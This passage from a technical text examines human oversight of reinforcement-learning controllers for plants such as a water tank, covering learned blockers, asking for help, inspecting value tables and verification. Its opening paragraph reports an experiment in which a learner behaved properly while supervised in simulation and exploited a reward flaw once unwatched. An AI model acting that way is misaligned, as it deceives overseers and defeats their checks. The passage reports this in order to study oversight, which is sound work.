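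Some methods search for the policy with the highest total reward without estimating action values. Langlois and Everitt tested one of these, an evolution strategy, in a toy environment with a "simulation" state and a "real" state. The reward had a flaw that the learner could exploit in either state. Before letting the learner act in the real state, a supervisor ran its policy in the simulation and stopped it if it exploited the flaw there. In all 100 training runs, the evolution strategy found a policy that behaved properly in the simulation and exploited the flaw in the real state. Q-learning tried to exploit the flaw in both states and was caught. Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning's behavior arguably preferable, although it earned less reward, because the overseer can see that something is wrong with the reward.

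### The experiment with three Atari games

Nothing in an Atari game is catastrophic, so Saunders and colleagues chose one outcome in each game to treat as unacceptable. In Pong, the paddle must not come close to the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders, the player must not shoot its own defensive barriers, and in Road Runner it must not lose a life on the first level. A player can avoid these outcomes at the last moment, so the overseer didn't need any skill at the game. The tank's overflow can be avoided at the last moment only if the valve acts instantly. With the slow valve, a person would have to block at level 17, well before any spill.

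Two of the researchers oversaw a new controller in each game for about four and a half hours, with the game slowed down so that they could react in time. They then paused the game and trained a neural network on the logged decisions as the blocker. It scores how likely each action is to be catastrophic and blocks every action that scores above a threshold. Because a missed catastrophe is far worse than a false alarm, the researchers recommend starting with a very low threshold and raising it only until the controller can learn the game. After that, the blocker supervised another 12 to 24 hours of play at full speed.

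Without oversight, the controllers caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With the human and then the blocker overseeing them, they caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. In Road Runner, deaths fell fiftyfold, from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame. That is still one death in every 10,000 frames, which would be too many if the overseer will not accept even one.

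The Pong blocker also worked with other controllers, including one that used a different learning method and one that the researchers had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. A plant's engineers could in principle keep a blocker when they replace the controller. However, the forbidden zone in Pong is a simple strip of screen. An early blocker for Road Runner, where the dangers are more varied, worked at first but failed late in the controller's training on situations unlike those in the blocker's training data.

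Saunders and colleagues also trained controllers that received the penalties but whose actions nobody blocked after the first phase. These controllers caused far fewer catastrophes than those without oversight, but they never stopped causing them. The researchers suspected catastrophic forgetting, which also affected the small network in the previous section when training at level 10 erased what it had learned about the danger of level 20.

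To test the idea in Pong, the researchers took a controller that had mastered the game with a blocker in place and counted how often it still tried to enter the forbidden zone. They varied whether the controller kept learning and whether it chose actions at random according to its probabilities or always took the most probable one.

| Learning | Choice of action | Attempts per episode |
|---|---|---|
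| Continues | Random | 0.012 |
| Continues | Most probable | 0.079 |
| Stopped | Random | 0.003 |
| Stopped | Most probable | 0 |

While learning continued, always taking the most probable action increased the attempts from about one in 83 episodes to one in 13. If random choice were the cause, this change would have reduced them. Stopping the learning reduced the attempts whether actions were sampled at random from the network's probabilities or the most probable one was always taken. The probability that the trained network gave to a catastrophic action moved between one in a billion and three in ten as training went on.

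The likely explanation is that a controller that has learned to stay out of the forbidden zone stops collecting experience of it, and the network gradually forgets to avoid it. The controller then tries the forbidden action again, receives the penalty and relearns. A blocker makes this relearning harmless by stopping the action, which would otherwise cause a catastrophe each time. A controller that stores its values in a table does not forget in this way, but a plant that uses a network and lets it keep learning has to run the blocker or mask permanently, however well the controller has behaved.

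The test for deciding when the human can stop is less reliable than the Pong results suggest. Saunders and colleagues end the human phase when the blocker performs well on examples kept out of its training. They had 120 catastrophic examples in Pong. If they had set aside 24 of these for testing, a blocker that misses one catastrophe in ten would still have had about an 8% chance of catching them all. Showing with 95% confidence that a blocker misses fewer than one in a thousand would take about 3,000 catastrophic test examples without a miss, and those examples would have to resemble the situations in which the blocker will be used.

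### How long a person has to watch

Saunders and colleagues estimate the human time C needed to train a blocker with a simple formula:

C = t × ρ × N

Here t is the average time the person takes to judge one observation, N is the number of catastrophic examples the blocker needs, and ρ (rho) is the ratio of all observations to those in which the controller proposes a catastrophic action. In Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and N was 120. Multiplying them gives 15,936 seconds, or about 4.4 hours.

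This was possible because ρ was low, as the new controller kept making the same mistake. After 200,000 frames the controller had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, and ρ rose to around 100,000. If the researchers had started with a controller that already avoided the zone this reliably, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 9.6 million seconds, or about 110 days without a break. Training the controller in simulation first is usually sensible, but it makes a blocker take longer to train on the real system.

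In a plant, collecting examples of dangerous actions takes longer when there is more time between decisions. Suppose a controller proposes one action a minute, and one proposal in 10,000 is dangerous. Collecting 120 dangerous examples would require 1.2 million proposals, which would take about 2.3 years. A person judging each proposal in 0.8 seconds would work for only 267 hours of that time and wait for the rest. With the tank's 15-minute steps, collection would take 34 years. Somebody would have to be available throughout, which raises problems of attention and delay in staffing the oversight.

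These figures assume that the blocker needs as many examples as in Pong. Dangers that depend on several variables would probably need more, since 120 examples were enough only because the Pong catastrophe was simple. But a plant with well-understood dangers may not need a trained blocker. When there are few states, Abel and colleagues' program stores each blocked pair of state and action in a table, and the person can stop after the controller has proposed every catastrophic action once. In normal demand, five such pairs lead to overflow in the tank with the slow valve. Five blocks would be enough, but the person could not be sure from watching alone that there was no sixth pair. The backward calculation from the overflow finds all five without watching the controller.

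Training a blocker is therefore worthwhile mainly for dangers that people can recognise but cannot write down as a rule, such as a pattern in a camera image. Engineers should write rules for tank levels and line loadings.

### Producing dangerous examples in simulation

The quickest way to reduce ρ is to show the person dangerous proposals more often. Saunders and colleagues did this in Space Invaders. After being blocked a few times, the controller learned to hide to the left of the first barrier and hardly ever moved under the other two. Waiting for it to move there would have taken an estimated 70 hours of labelling, so they started some episodes with the player in the centre or on the right.

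Engineers can do the same with a simulated tank by starting runs with the tank nearly full or just before a peak. If half the proposed actions in these runs were dangerous, ρ would be 2, and labelling would take just over three minutes if the other figures matched those from Pong. It would really take longer, because the blocker also needs safe examples from the rest of the tank's range. Without them, it might block almost everything.

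Abel and colleagues suggest making additional examples by adding noise to real states and keeping their labels. Near a boundary between safe and catastrophic states, the noise can make the label wrong. Leaving the slow valve open is safe at level 16 and catastrophic at 17, so if the noise moves a safe example from 16 to 17, the blocker learns to allow an overflow. It would be safer to vary only things that don't affect the danger, such as the time of day in the overflow examples.

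Simulated examples require a simulator, and a plant may not have one. Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, trained a network on recordings of past driving and used it as the simulator. They tested this on a car-racing game with real users. A user drives in the learned simulator for a few minutes and can go onto the grass or hit obstacles without consequences. The program shows the user pairs of short clips from these drives. The user picks the better clip and can mark the other as unsafe. A preference based on safety counts for more in training than an ordinary one, for example 1 against 0.75 on a scale where 0.5 means no preference. The program learns a reward from these answers and uses it to plan the car's actions.

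The users' own drives needed much less computing than earlier ways of generating clips, and sometimes led to better driving. Adding safety reasons could make the driving safer, but sometimes reduced performance or another aspect of safety. The main difficulty for a plant is that its recordings would contain very few dangerous moments, so a simulator learned from them would be least reliable where the person most needs it. The method produces a reward and a planner, so engineers would still need something to block dangerous actions if the learned reward was wrong.

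### Asking the person only near danger

Much of the time, the controller is far from a critical state and the person has nothing to do. Saunders and colleagues propose calling the person only when the controller approaches a dangerous or unfamiliar region. For every new kind of catastrophe, the program that decides when to call must either block the action itself or make sure that a person is watching. It can also block an unfamiliar action immediately and let the person review it later, which works as long as the fallback stays safe. If the tank is at 15 and the program closes the valve, the water lasts 15 steps at normal demand but only seven full steps at peak demand.

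Asking the person to judge only some proposals saves attention, but it doesn't shorten the wait for examples. Suppose the plant with one decision a minute spends 1% of its time near danger, and all the dangerous proposals occur then. The person would judge 12,000 proposals instead of 1.2 million, and the work would take less than three hours. Collecting the 120 examples would still take 2.3 years. Only simulated examples or a less careful controller can shorten the wait.

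*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) formalizes the idea. The controller can act or ask a mentor, and its score is the product of the probabilities of avoiding catastrophe at each step. This is much stricter than an average, since a controller that is safe with probability 0.9999 at each decision has only a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe over 10,000 decisions, or about a week at one decision a minute. The aim is for the controller to become almost as safe as the mentor while asking less and less often.

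*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) uses a similar model. The controller acts alone in states close to ones it has already asked about and asks for help elsewhere. It is hard for engineers to decide what counts as close. If a person has approved leaving the slow valve open at level 16, a controller that treats 17 as familiar will leave it open there too. The allowed distance has to be smaller than the gap between the last safe state and the first dangerous one, so the engineers need to know roughly where the danger begins. A controller that is nearly as safe as its mentor may also still be unsafe, because the mentor may make mistakes.

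Experiments from 2025 and 2026 show large reductions in human effort. In *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025), the learner itself requests help. After 5,000 steps in simulation, it performed almost as well as Proxy Value Propagation, which needs continuous monitoring. The "expert" in these tests was a trained program that could answer instantly in any state, so the result provides little evidence of how well a person would cope when called at short notice.

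The largest reduction in human intervention comes from tests on a real robot arm in a laboratory. UniIntervene++ (October 2026), the successor to *UniIntervene*, learns when to leave the controller in charge and when to replace it with one of two automatic helpers. One steers the arm back towards a path from a successful demonstration, and the other carries out a plan written in code. Over five tasks, including inserting a USB plug and folding a towel, the human intervention rate was 0.77%, compared with 54.03% for HIL-SERL, and the average success rate was 89.67%, compared with 83.67%.

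The helpers are in effect fallback actions that the program chooses by learned value, and most plants could provide something similar, such as an existing automatic level control. But the program learns its choices from success at the task and a penalty for helping. A low intervention rate means that the arm rarely needed a person to finish the job, and it doesn't measure how many dangerous moments went unnoticed. UniIntervene++ also withdraws its helpers at regular intervals to test how well the controller performs alone, and it ends the test if the arm strays too far or a person takes over. At a tank, the overflow mask would have to stay on during these tests to give the protection that a person with an override still provides in the laboratory.

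## Checking by inspection that learning has converged

Before engineers rely on a trained controller, they need to know three things. The first is whether its values have settled, so that more experience would hardly change them. The second is whether those values are right for the simulator, so that the highest value in each state belongs to the best action there. The third is whether the controller is safe in the plant. A table of values can settle and still be wrong, and a controller whose table is exactly right for a simulated tank can still flood a real one whose valve closes slowly.

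### What convergence requires

*An Elementary Proof that Q-learning Converges Almost Surely* (2021) gives the conditions under which a table of action values reaches the correct numbers. For every action in every state, the learning rates α used on its successive trials must satisfy

Σ α = ∞ and Σ α² < ∞

The first sum must be infinite so that the entry can move away from any starting value, however wrong. Since no rate exceeds 1, the controller must therefore try every action in every state infinitely many times. The second sum must be finite so that the updates become small enough for random variation to average out.

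Learning rates of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on meet both conditions, while a constant rate of 0.5 meets only the first. Rates that halve each time (1/2, 1/4, 1/8) meet only the second, and 29% of the starting value stays in the entry permanently. The updates still shrink to zero, so the table looks converged even though its values are wrong.

*Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs* (2026) points out that these sums grow only when the controller visits the pair. If the controller cannot reach a state, or enters a group of states it cannot leave, the conditions fail for the pairs it cannot visit. An action mask creates such gaps by design. If the update's max term also ignores masked actions, the theorem applies to the smaller problem without those actions and gives no assurance about the masked entries.

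Softmax exploration meets the visiting requirement in theory, because it never gives an action a probability of zero. In practice, a controller that has learned to hold the tank at 10 almost stops learning about levels near the top. Once its values have settled, with a discount factor of 0.1 and a temperature of 1, it opens the valve on about one in 100,000 visits to level 13 in normal demand, and it seldom reaches that level. Welham avoided this in simulation by training on random actions from random states.

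### Why a constant rate keeps the values moving

A constant learning rate does no harm if the same action in the same state always has the same result. Once the values of the next state have settled, a rate of 0.5 halves the remaining error on each trial. For this predictable case, Riddle (1998) lists conditions that include bounded rewards and endless visits, but does not require the rate to shrink. The simplified tank is predictable in this way, but Welham used a constant rate of 0.5 for his demand problem, which is unpredictable because customers' demand varies at random.

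If the noise in the rewards has variance σ², an entry updated at a constant rate ends up with a variance of its own:

α σ² / (2 − α)

With a constant learning rate of 0.5, the variance of each learned value levels off at a third of σ², the variance of a single reward. For example, when the slow valve is open at level 17, leaving it open is only 1.04 points worse than closing it, even with the extra penalty for an overflow. If demand varies enough to move the level by about a fifth of a unit, each reward has a standard deviation of about 3 points. The learned values of the two actions then keep fluctuating so much that leaving the valve open, the dangerous action, has the higher value about a third of the time. With a learning rate of 1/n, where n is the number of times an action has been tried, about 90 trials of each action would reduce this to 1%.

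Zhang and Xie (2024) proved in *Constant Stepsize Q-learning* that when a Q-table is trained at a small constant learning rate, its starting values quickly stop mattering, but its values never settle. They keep fluctuating around an average that is wrong by an amount roughly proportional to the rate. Averaging many successive versions of the table removes the fluctuation, and training at two different rates can remove most of the remaining error. If the average at rate α is wrong by αB and the average at 2α is wrong by 2αB, then twice the first average minus the second gives the correct value.

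Engineers can use this as a check even if they don't use the corrected values, because a ranking that changes between the two averages is not yet reliable. The proof offers little assurance for Welham's tables. It covers only rates below a limit that shrinks as the table grows, and 0.5 is almost certainly far above that limit for a table with millions of entries. The result on the remaining error also assumes that each state has a single best action, but opening and closing tie at level 10 in the simplified tank.

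### An inspection in five steps

The inspection starts with the visit counts, which the training program keeps in the second table suggested earlier. A count of zero for a state the plant can reach is a fault, and so is a count too low for the learning rate, such as a single trial at a rate of 0.5.

Next, the engineers look at recent updates. They should record the gap between the old estimate and the new evidence before the program multiplies that gap by the learning rate, because a tiny rate makes every update look small. The pattern of the gaps often indicates their cause.

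| Recent gaps for one entry | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| None recorded for a long time | The controller no longer tries the action |
| Scattered around zero and getting no smaller | Random demand, or other noise in the results |
| Jumping between two distinct sizes | A variable is missing from the state |
| Nearly all positive or nearly all negative | Later states are still changing, or the plant itself is |
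| Growing | The discount factor is above 1 |

A missing variable is easy to mistake for noise. If the state leaves out the position of the slow valve, a "close" command at level 18 sometimes lowers the water to 17, for a reward of +15, and sometimes lets it rise to 19, for a reward of −17. Adding the valve's position to the state will settle that entry, but more training will not. Small gaps can also be misleading when the harm comes many steps after the mistake, as with the empty tank. Each update carries a value back only one step, so the entry for the early mistake can stay at a wrong value until the entries for the later steps have changed.

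The third check is to plot the value of opening the valve minus the value of closing it, for every level and time of day. In the simplified tank, this difference should be positive below level 10 and negative above it during normal demand. During a peak, the level where it changes sign should rise to between 11 and 12. If the difference is the same at all hours, the controller has not learned to use the clock. If it is zero everywhere, the estimates do not depend on the action.

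The engineers then read the values in every critical state on their list. With a discount factor of 0.1, the safe action leads by 40.5 points at a full tank with an instant valve and by 18.8 points at level 2 on the last step of a peak. With the slow valve open at level 17, it leads by 1.04 points, and at level 10, three steps before the peak, the two actions are nearly tied. The last two results are faults, even if the values have settled. More training would not correct them, so the engineers need a higher discount factor, a frozen value or a mask.

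A person could not read the whole list at Welham's resolution, because the entry "valve open, reading 15 or higher" alone covers 501 levels at 2,400 times of day, or about 1.2 million states. A program has to check every state and report the exceptions, which are states where the excluded action leads, the lead is smaller than the noise, or either count is too low.

Finally, the engineers run the controller in simulation from each critical state, first with the mask off to see what the controller has learned, then with it on to test the system that will be deployed. Each run must last longer than the slowest harm takes to develop, so a run that starts with an empty tank must continue to the end of the next peak. The engineers look for overflows and also for a less obvious fault, frequent blocking by the mask, which means the controller is relying on the mask for ordinary decisions. When demand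 is random, one clean run from each state proves little. About 300 clean runs are needed to show with 95% confidence that fewer than one run in a hundred fails.

### Welham's controllers as a worked case

Welham used several of these checks on four versions of his simulated tank. The basic version had constant flows. The gravity version drained at a rate proportional to the square root of the water's height, and the capacity version also limited how much the outflow pipe could carry. The demand version added the morning and evening peaks. In each version, the valve was either binary (fully open or fully closed) or "decimal" (adjustable in tenths).

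He started with 10,000 training samples and increased the number until performance was acceptable. On the demand problem, Q-learning reached his upper limit of 100 million samples, while hardware limited the actor network to 10,000 and the critic to 100,000. Q-learning therefore had at least a thousand times as much data as either network.

He tested each trained controller 25 times on each problem, starting from a random level and time and running for 1,000 steps. He plotted the median level and the band between the 25th and 75th percentiles, then judged the curves on a scale from "optimal" to "catastrophic failure". This kind of plot is useful for comparing typical performance, but it can hide accidents. The tank could overflow in up to six of the 25 runs and run dry in another six without affecting the band. Even if none of the 25 runs failed, the true failure rate could be as high as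 11%.

An operator can quickly check a single decision from the program's written explanation. In Welham's example, with the level at 1.0 and the time at 1.8 hours, the explanation lists a much higher value for opening the valve than for closing it. Such lists become harder to use with more actions and variables. According to *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026), earlier research found that the raw rewards and costs of complex controllers overwhelmed people.

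Welham drew a three-dimensional surface of the difference between opening and closing. The Q-learning surface varied with the time of day, sloped downwards as the level rose and crossed zero near level 10. The critic's surface changed sign near 10 too, but was only slightly negative above that level. Welham suggested that this was because the outflow corrects a tank that is too full but not one that is too empty. An inspector should look further into an asymmetry like this, since Welham's utility function penalises levels above and below 10 equally within the tank. He had also trained the critic to predict only the immediate reward, so its surface could not show harm that takes more than one step to arrive.

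The thesis contradicts itself about which controller did better on the binary demand problem. The results chapter reports that the actor-critic network was close to optimal and that Q-learning did worse, filling the tank much more slowly. The conclusions chapter reports that Q-learning was near-optimal and the actor-critic network only acceptable, holding the level at around 8. The chapters also disagree about the basic problem. One describes both controllers as near-optimal, while the other states that the actor-critic network was never implemented for it. The flows printed for the basic problem, 0.5 in and 1 out, would drain the tank even with the valve open, so they are probably reversed.

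Both chapters report that Q-learning did better on the decimal demand problem. The thesis is reasonable evidence that a tabular method can learn to control a simulated tank, but it does not establish which method is better with a binary valve. None of the work involved a physical tank or measured demand.

### Entries that the controller never tried

Welham's figures allow an estimate of how much of the table his training covered. Suppose the demand problem had 2,000 levels and 2,400 times of day, which gives 4.8 million states. With two actions per state, the table has 9.6 million entries. If the 100 million samples were spread uniformly at random across them, each entry would receive 10.4 on average, and the chance that a given entry received none would be e^(−10.4), or about 0.003%.

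| Valve settings | Entries | Average trials per entry | Entries never tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.6 million | 10.4 | About 290 |
| 10 | 48 million | 2.1 | About 6 million |

With ten settings, one entry in eight is still at its starting value of zero, and about 74% of states have at least one untried action. Another quarter of the entries have had only one trial. (If "fully closed" is an eleventh setting, about 8 million of 53 million entries are untried.)

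A zero can mean that an action was never tried, or it can be the correct value of an action that leaves the utility unchanged. As the example at level 2 showed, a zero for an untried action is dangerous where every real outcome is a loss. In the simplified tank, this is the case at half of the levels during peaks, which take up a quarter of the day, so about 36 of the 290 gaps would fall there. In about half of those 36, the untried action is closing the valve.

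These gaps are almost invisible on a surface plot. A plot drawn from a grid of 100 by 100 points would include, on average, fewer than one of the 290. If the program instead averaged the states around each grid point, each plotted value would combine 480 states. An untried zero for closing at level 2 changes the difference there by 33.9 points, but it would move the average by only 0.07, so the surface would still look smooth. The engineers should draw a second plot with the same axes that shows the lowest visit count in each block, so that even a single zero count stands out.

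Good test runs don't rule out gaps in the table either. Q-learning performed near-optimally on Welham's simpler decimal problems, yet if those also used 2,000 levels and ten settings, 10,000 samples would leave about 61% of the entries untried. Below the target level, any tried action that raises the water has a positive value, which is higher than the zero stored for each untried action, so the controller can do well with most of its table untried.

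The coverage estimate also casts doubt on one of Welham's explanations. He suggested that Q-learning often did worse with a binary valve because, in a state it has never seen, it picks an action at random and has a 50% chance of picking the worst one. But if 100 million samples were spread evenly across the states in the demand problem, each state would get about 21, and practically none would be unseen. Noise from the constant learning rate is at least as plausible a cause.

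### Showing people what the controller treats as critical

Engineers can also compare their own list of critical states with the controller's. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, count a state as critical for a trained controller if its best action is much better than the average action:

max Q(s, a) − mean Q(s, a) > t

Here t is a threshold that the designer chooses. People look at what the controller does in these states and check whether it takes the wrong action, treats a harmless state as critical, or leaves out a state that they know to be critical.

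This is the expected loss from one random action, which earlier came to 20.2 points at a full tank with an instant valve. The loss is 9.4 points at level 2 on the last step of a peak, but only 0.5 for the slow valve at level 17 and almost zero at level 10 before the peak. The engineers' most important entries would therefore be missing from the controller's list, and their absence is a useful warning if somebody notices it.

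Huang and colleagues' first study suggests that people may not notice when a critical state is missing or unnecessary. They recruited 72 people online, showed some of them a set of critical states for a controller that plays Pong, and told the others only that the controller won 95% of its games. Some sets contained a deliberate fault. A wrong action clearly reduced people's trust, but a missing or unnecessary critical state did not reduce it significantly. Participants who saw sets with a missing or unnecessary state tended to take control more often, though this effect was also weak. Almost half of those who saw a fully correct set still chose to take control in a state like one the controller had just handled well.

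The second study used two controllers trained in a driving simulator. They crashed about equally often, once per 700 and once per 640 steps, but the less trained one failed in some simple traffic situations. Each of 60 participants saw both controllers in ten critical states, in ten random states or on a one-minute drive. Those who saw critical states chose to take control significantly more often from the less trained controller, while the other two groups did not. The critical-states group also trusted the more trained controller more, but not significantly.

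Participants who saw critical states were also less likely to take over from either controller, including the worse one. An inspection that makes plant operators more relaxed about a faulty controller could do harm. Huang and colleagues also note that their approach depends on people who know the task well enough to work out what is missing from a small sample. A program can find what is missing more reliably by comparing the engineers' full list with the controller's values.

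Later user studies give little reason to expect more from explanations. *ACTER* (2024) generates alternative sequences of actions that would have avoided a failure. In its user study, these did not help non-experts identify and correct failures any better than explanations that only pointed out the responsible actions. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) found that a new kind of summary helped people answer questions about how several controllers coordinate. Correct answers show that people understand what a controller does, but they don't show that the controller works well.

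Engineers can test their own plant's inspectors instead of relying on these results. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) deliberately built faulty simulated-driving controllers that changed behaviour after a particular event, and had thirteen graduate students look for that event. The tank's engineers could similarly reset a few entries to zero or reverse two values just before a peak. Inspectors who miss these planted faults have probably missed real ones.

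### Decision trees and proofs

A decision tree replaces the controller's calculations with a series of questions, such as "Is the reading 15 or higher?", that end in an action. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced a method called VIPER for extracting such trees from a trained network:

1. The program runs the network, or the latest tree in later rounds, and records the states it reaches.
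2. It looks up the network's action in each of those states and adds it to a growing set of examples.
3. It draws a training sample in which a state appears more often if the gap between its best and worst action values is larger.
4. It fits a new tree to the sample and repeats the process, keeping the best tree at the end.

The third step made the trees much smaller. For Atari Pong, VIPER needed 769 nodes to match the network's perfect score, compared with 7,967 for an older method. But the step also carries any fault in the values into the tree. With Welham's discount factor, a recorded visit to the full tank with an instant valve would have about forty times the weight of a visit to level 17 with the slow valve. A visit to level 10 before the peak would have almost no weight.

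A person can read the resulting decision tree only if it is small enough. A tree with three nodes was enough to balance a simulated pole on a cart, and anyone can check a tree of that size. A simulated running robot needed a tree with 9,757 nodes. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that a person cannot work through the rules behind a decision in a deep tree unaided, although a program can always trace them.

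Formal verification does not need a human to read the controller. Engineers write down the physics, the controller's rules and the property they want, and a program searches for any case that breaks the property. Bastani and colleagues tried this on a simplified Pong. They wanted to prove that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen always returns there, which means the paddle never misses. Their 31-node tree had played perfectly in tests, but the program found that when the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle moved back and forth and could miss it.

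They found two repairs. One added a rule at the top of the tree, and the other made the paddle slightly longer. After either change, the program proved in under five seconds that the tree never loses. In a plant, the best response to a failed proof may be a physical change like the second repair, such as a faster valve or a larger tank.

The proof applies to the tree and would not cover the network it came from, so engineers have to install the tree itself to benefit from it. The original network did not share the counterexample, but Bastani and colleagues had no way of knowing whether it had others. Checking the network directly is much slower. In Atari Pong, they measured how far a state could change before the controller's action changed. This took under three seconds per state for the tree. For a network, four states took between 12 and 649 seconds each, and the fifth was unfinished after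 an hour.

A small table is simple to verify. The tank has only 4,032 states, counting valve positions and time, so a program can start from each state where failure is still avoidable and follow the controller's choices until the tank fails or the sequence repeats. If demand is uncertain, the program has to follow every possible demand. A controller that still explores can pass only if an action mask removes the dangerous actions.

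Such a program covers every state in the model, unlike a person reading values or watching trial runs. But it checks only the properties somebody has written down, and it needs a model of the plant. Bastani and colleagues could not prove that their Atari Pong controller never loses, because they had no equations for that version of the game. Their proof for the moving cart covered only ten steps and used simplified physics.

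### From the simulator to the plant

Neither a proof nor any of the other checks would reveal a mistake in the simulator, such as a simulated valve that closes instantly. The engineers have to find such mistakes by comparing the simulator with the plant, for example by timing the real valve and checking predicted levels against recorded ones.

Engineers can also change the simulator to find out which errors matter. When Welham replaced his round tank with a rectangular one, the results stayed the same. A larger inflow made both controllers more erratic, and it caused catastrophic failure on problems where the actor-critic network already let the level swing widely. Setting the target close to 0 or 20 sometimes did the same. An engineer who saw these results would measure the real inflow carefully and worry less about the tank's shape.

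Evidence from working plants is scarce. The best evidence comes from BCOOLER, a controller that engineers trained on live cooling systems. According to *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, early versions of its network predicted energy use accurately while almost ignoring the controller's actions. The older rule-based system that produced most of the data had rarely varied those actions, so the network could predict well without them. The average prediction error did not reveal this problem, even though the controller needed the predictions to choose between actions.

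The engineers found the fault by testing differences between action values. They changed one action in a recorded situation and compared the resulting change in the prediction with what they expected from expert knowledge and past data. For example, running one chiller instead of two when little cooling is needed should save energy. They collected a few dozen such relationships, combined the results into a single score, and made that score the main factor in deciding whether to deploy a new model. They accepted a larger average prediction error if the score was better.

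They also regularly compared BCOOLER's decisions with the older system's, and found cases where overly strict constraints had ruled out actions the older system was using.

BCOOLER used 9% less energy than the existing controls at one site and 13% less at the other, but the trials were too short to measure how much the inspection contributed. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the evidence as two live field experiments rather than a broad, lasting rollout. The engineers retrained the network every day, and sensor readings drifted, then jumped when someone recalibrated the sensors. A single inspection before deployment therefore soon goes out of date, so the checks have to run again whenever the values or the plant change.

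## Staffing and running the human oversight

To prevent an accident, a person watching a controller has to notice the problem, understand it, decide what to do and send a command, and the equipment has to respond, all before the plant reaches its limit. Engineers should add up how long these steps take before they rely on a person, because the total determines which dangers a control room can handle and which need a mask or a hand-set value in advance.

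### The time budget

In *Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures*, Mussi, Metelli and colleagues use the term Last Time To Decide for the latest moment an action can start and still take effect by the deadline. When a power line is overloaded, for example, the remedy has to take effect before the line expands with heat and disconnects automatically.

Suppose the water tank is at level 12 under normal demand with its slow valve open. The water will reach the brim in eight steps and the valve takes three steps to close, so the command to close it must be sent within five. An operator who takes one step to notice the alarm, two to understand it, one to decide and one to send the command uses all five. The alarm must therefore sound by level 12 for this operator, while a program that acts at once could wait until level 17.

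The margins for sensor error and delay lower the limit by another 2, so the operator would have to start responding at a reading of 10. That is the controller's target, so an alarm set there would sound during normal operation. If demand could fall so low that an open valve raised the level by 2 a step, the last safe level would be 4, with the tank only a fifth full.

Staffing changes these limits. With 15-minute steps, a five-step delay is 75 minutes, which is realistic for an on-call engineer who has to wake up at night and travel to the site. Someone at a desk in the control room might do everything within one step, which raises the limit from 12 to 16. But if two tanks sound the alarm together and the on-call engineer deals with them one after the other, the second tank waits ten steps, which lowers its limit to 7.

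The engineers should also plan for a slow response instead of an average one. If the on-call engineer usually takes five steps to respond but sometimes takes eight, the tank will sometimes overflow with the alarm set at level 12. An alarm limit of 9 allows for the eight-step response.

### Which dangers a person can guard against live

Live oversight works when an alarm can give the operator enough time to respond without sounding constantly. This is possible for the large fuel tank in the earlier example. Its level rises by about 0.04 m a minute, so allowing the operator ten minutes would lower the cut-off from 19.92 m to 19.52 m, a loss of 2% of the tank's height. The small water tank with an on-call engineer does not meet this condition, so it needs a mask that closes the valve automatically.

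Within one plant, a person may have time to approve some kinds of action but not others. BCOOLER, a controller that engineers trained on live cooling systems, chose up to 12 settings every five minutes. A person approving each set would have to make 288 decisions a day. But the plant's rules allowed a chiller to switch on or off no more than once every two hours, and a person could easily approve decisions at that pace. According to *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, the engineers used handwritten rules to set the number of chillers, because its effects lasted much longer than those of the other settings.

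Mussi and colleagues describe a similar range of response times in transport. Air traffic supervisors can plan up to two hours ahead when they know the military will close part of the airspace, but they have only minutes to respond to a sudden staff shortage. Railway dispatchers have minutes to respond to an accident and up to a few hours to reroute trains around a temporary obstruction. A reinforcement-learning controller could wait for human approval in the slower cases, but people have to agree on the permitted responses beforehand for the faster ones.

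### Attention, trust and skill

An operator who supervises a good controller has very little to do. Suppose, as in the earlier labelling example, that the controller proposes one action a minute and one proposal in 10,000 is dangerous. An eight-hour shift contains 480 proposals, so the operator would see a dangerous one about once in 21 shifts. With the tank's 15-minute steps, the operator would see one about once in 310 shifts, which is more than a year's work. The operator then has to recognise the danger and take over correctly with almost no recent practice.

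Calling the operator only when an alarm detects danger takes less of their attention, but some alarms will be false. If the alarm also sounds for 1% of harmless proposals, a plant with one decision a minute will have about 100 false alarms a week and one real one, so an operator who dismissed every alarm without looking would be right 99% of the time.

Mussi and colleagues warn that current decision-support systems often add monotonous monitoring, which makes operators less engaged. They also warn against trusting a system more than it deserves. In their example, a power grid operator follows the system's recommendations in an emergency and neglects a manual step needed to relieve an overloaded line, so the failure spreads. Because theirs is a perspective paper based on workshops and earlier research, it does not measure these risks.

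In *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024), Abbas, Amazu and colleagues asked 47 graduate chemical engineering students to run a simulated formaldehyde plant. Each student worked through three scenarios of 15 to 18 minutes, with faults such as a failed nitrogen supply or a cooling problem that set off a flood of alarms.

All the students had written procedures on screen. One group also had a suggestion box that combined two programs. A probabilistic model built from expert knowledge predicted the fault and identified its cause, sometimes before any alarm sounded. A reinforcement-learning controller then recommended an exact setting, which the student had to enter by hand. The box blinked whenever the advice changed.

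The students with advice reacted sooner, recovered the plant faster, followed the correct procedure more closely and had fewer alarms. They also reported a lower workload. However, they scored lower on two questionnaires about how well they understood the situation. The final consequences for the plant were almost the same in both groups. Eye tracking showed that students with the suggestion box concentrated on it more than on the procedures. The abstract's claim that the system increased situational awareness contradicts the comparison between the groups.

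Among the students who received advice, those with more industry experience tended to prefer the written procedures, while those with the least followed the advice and ignored the procedures. If plant operators behaved the same way, the least experienced would be the least likely to check the advice. But this pattern comes from a few individuals, and Abbas and colleagues also found that students who acknowledged the advice more often had higher awareness scores.

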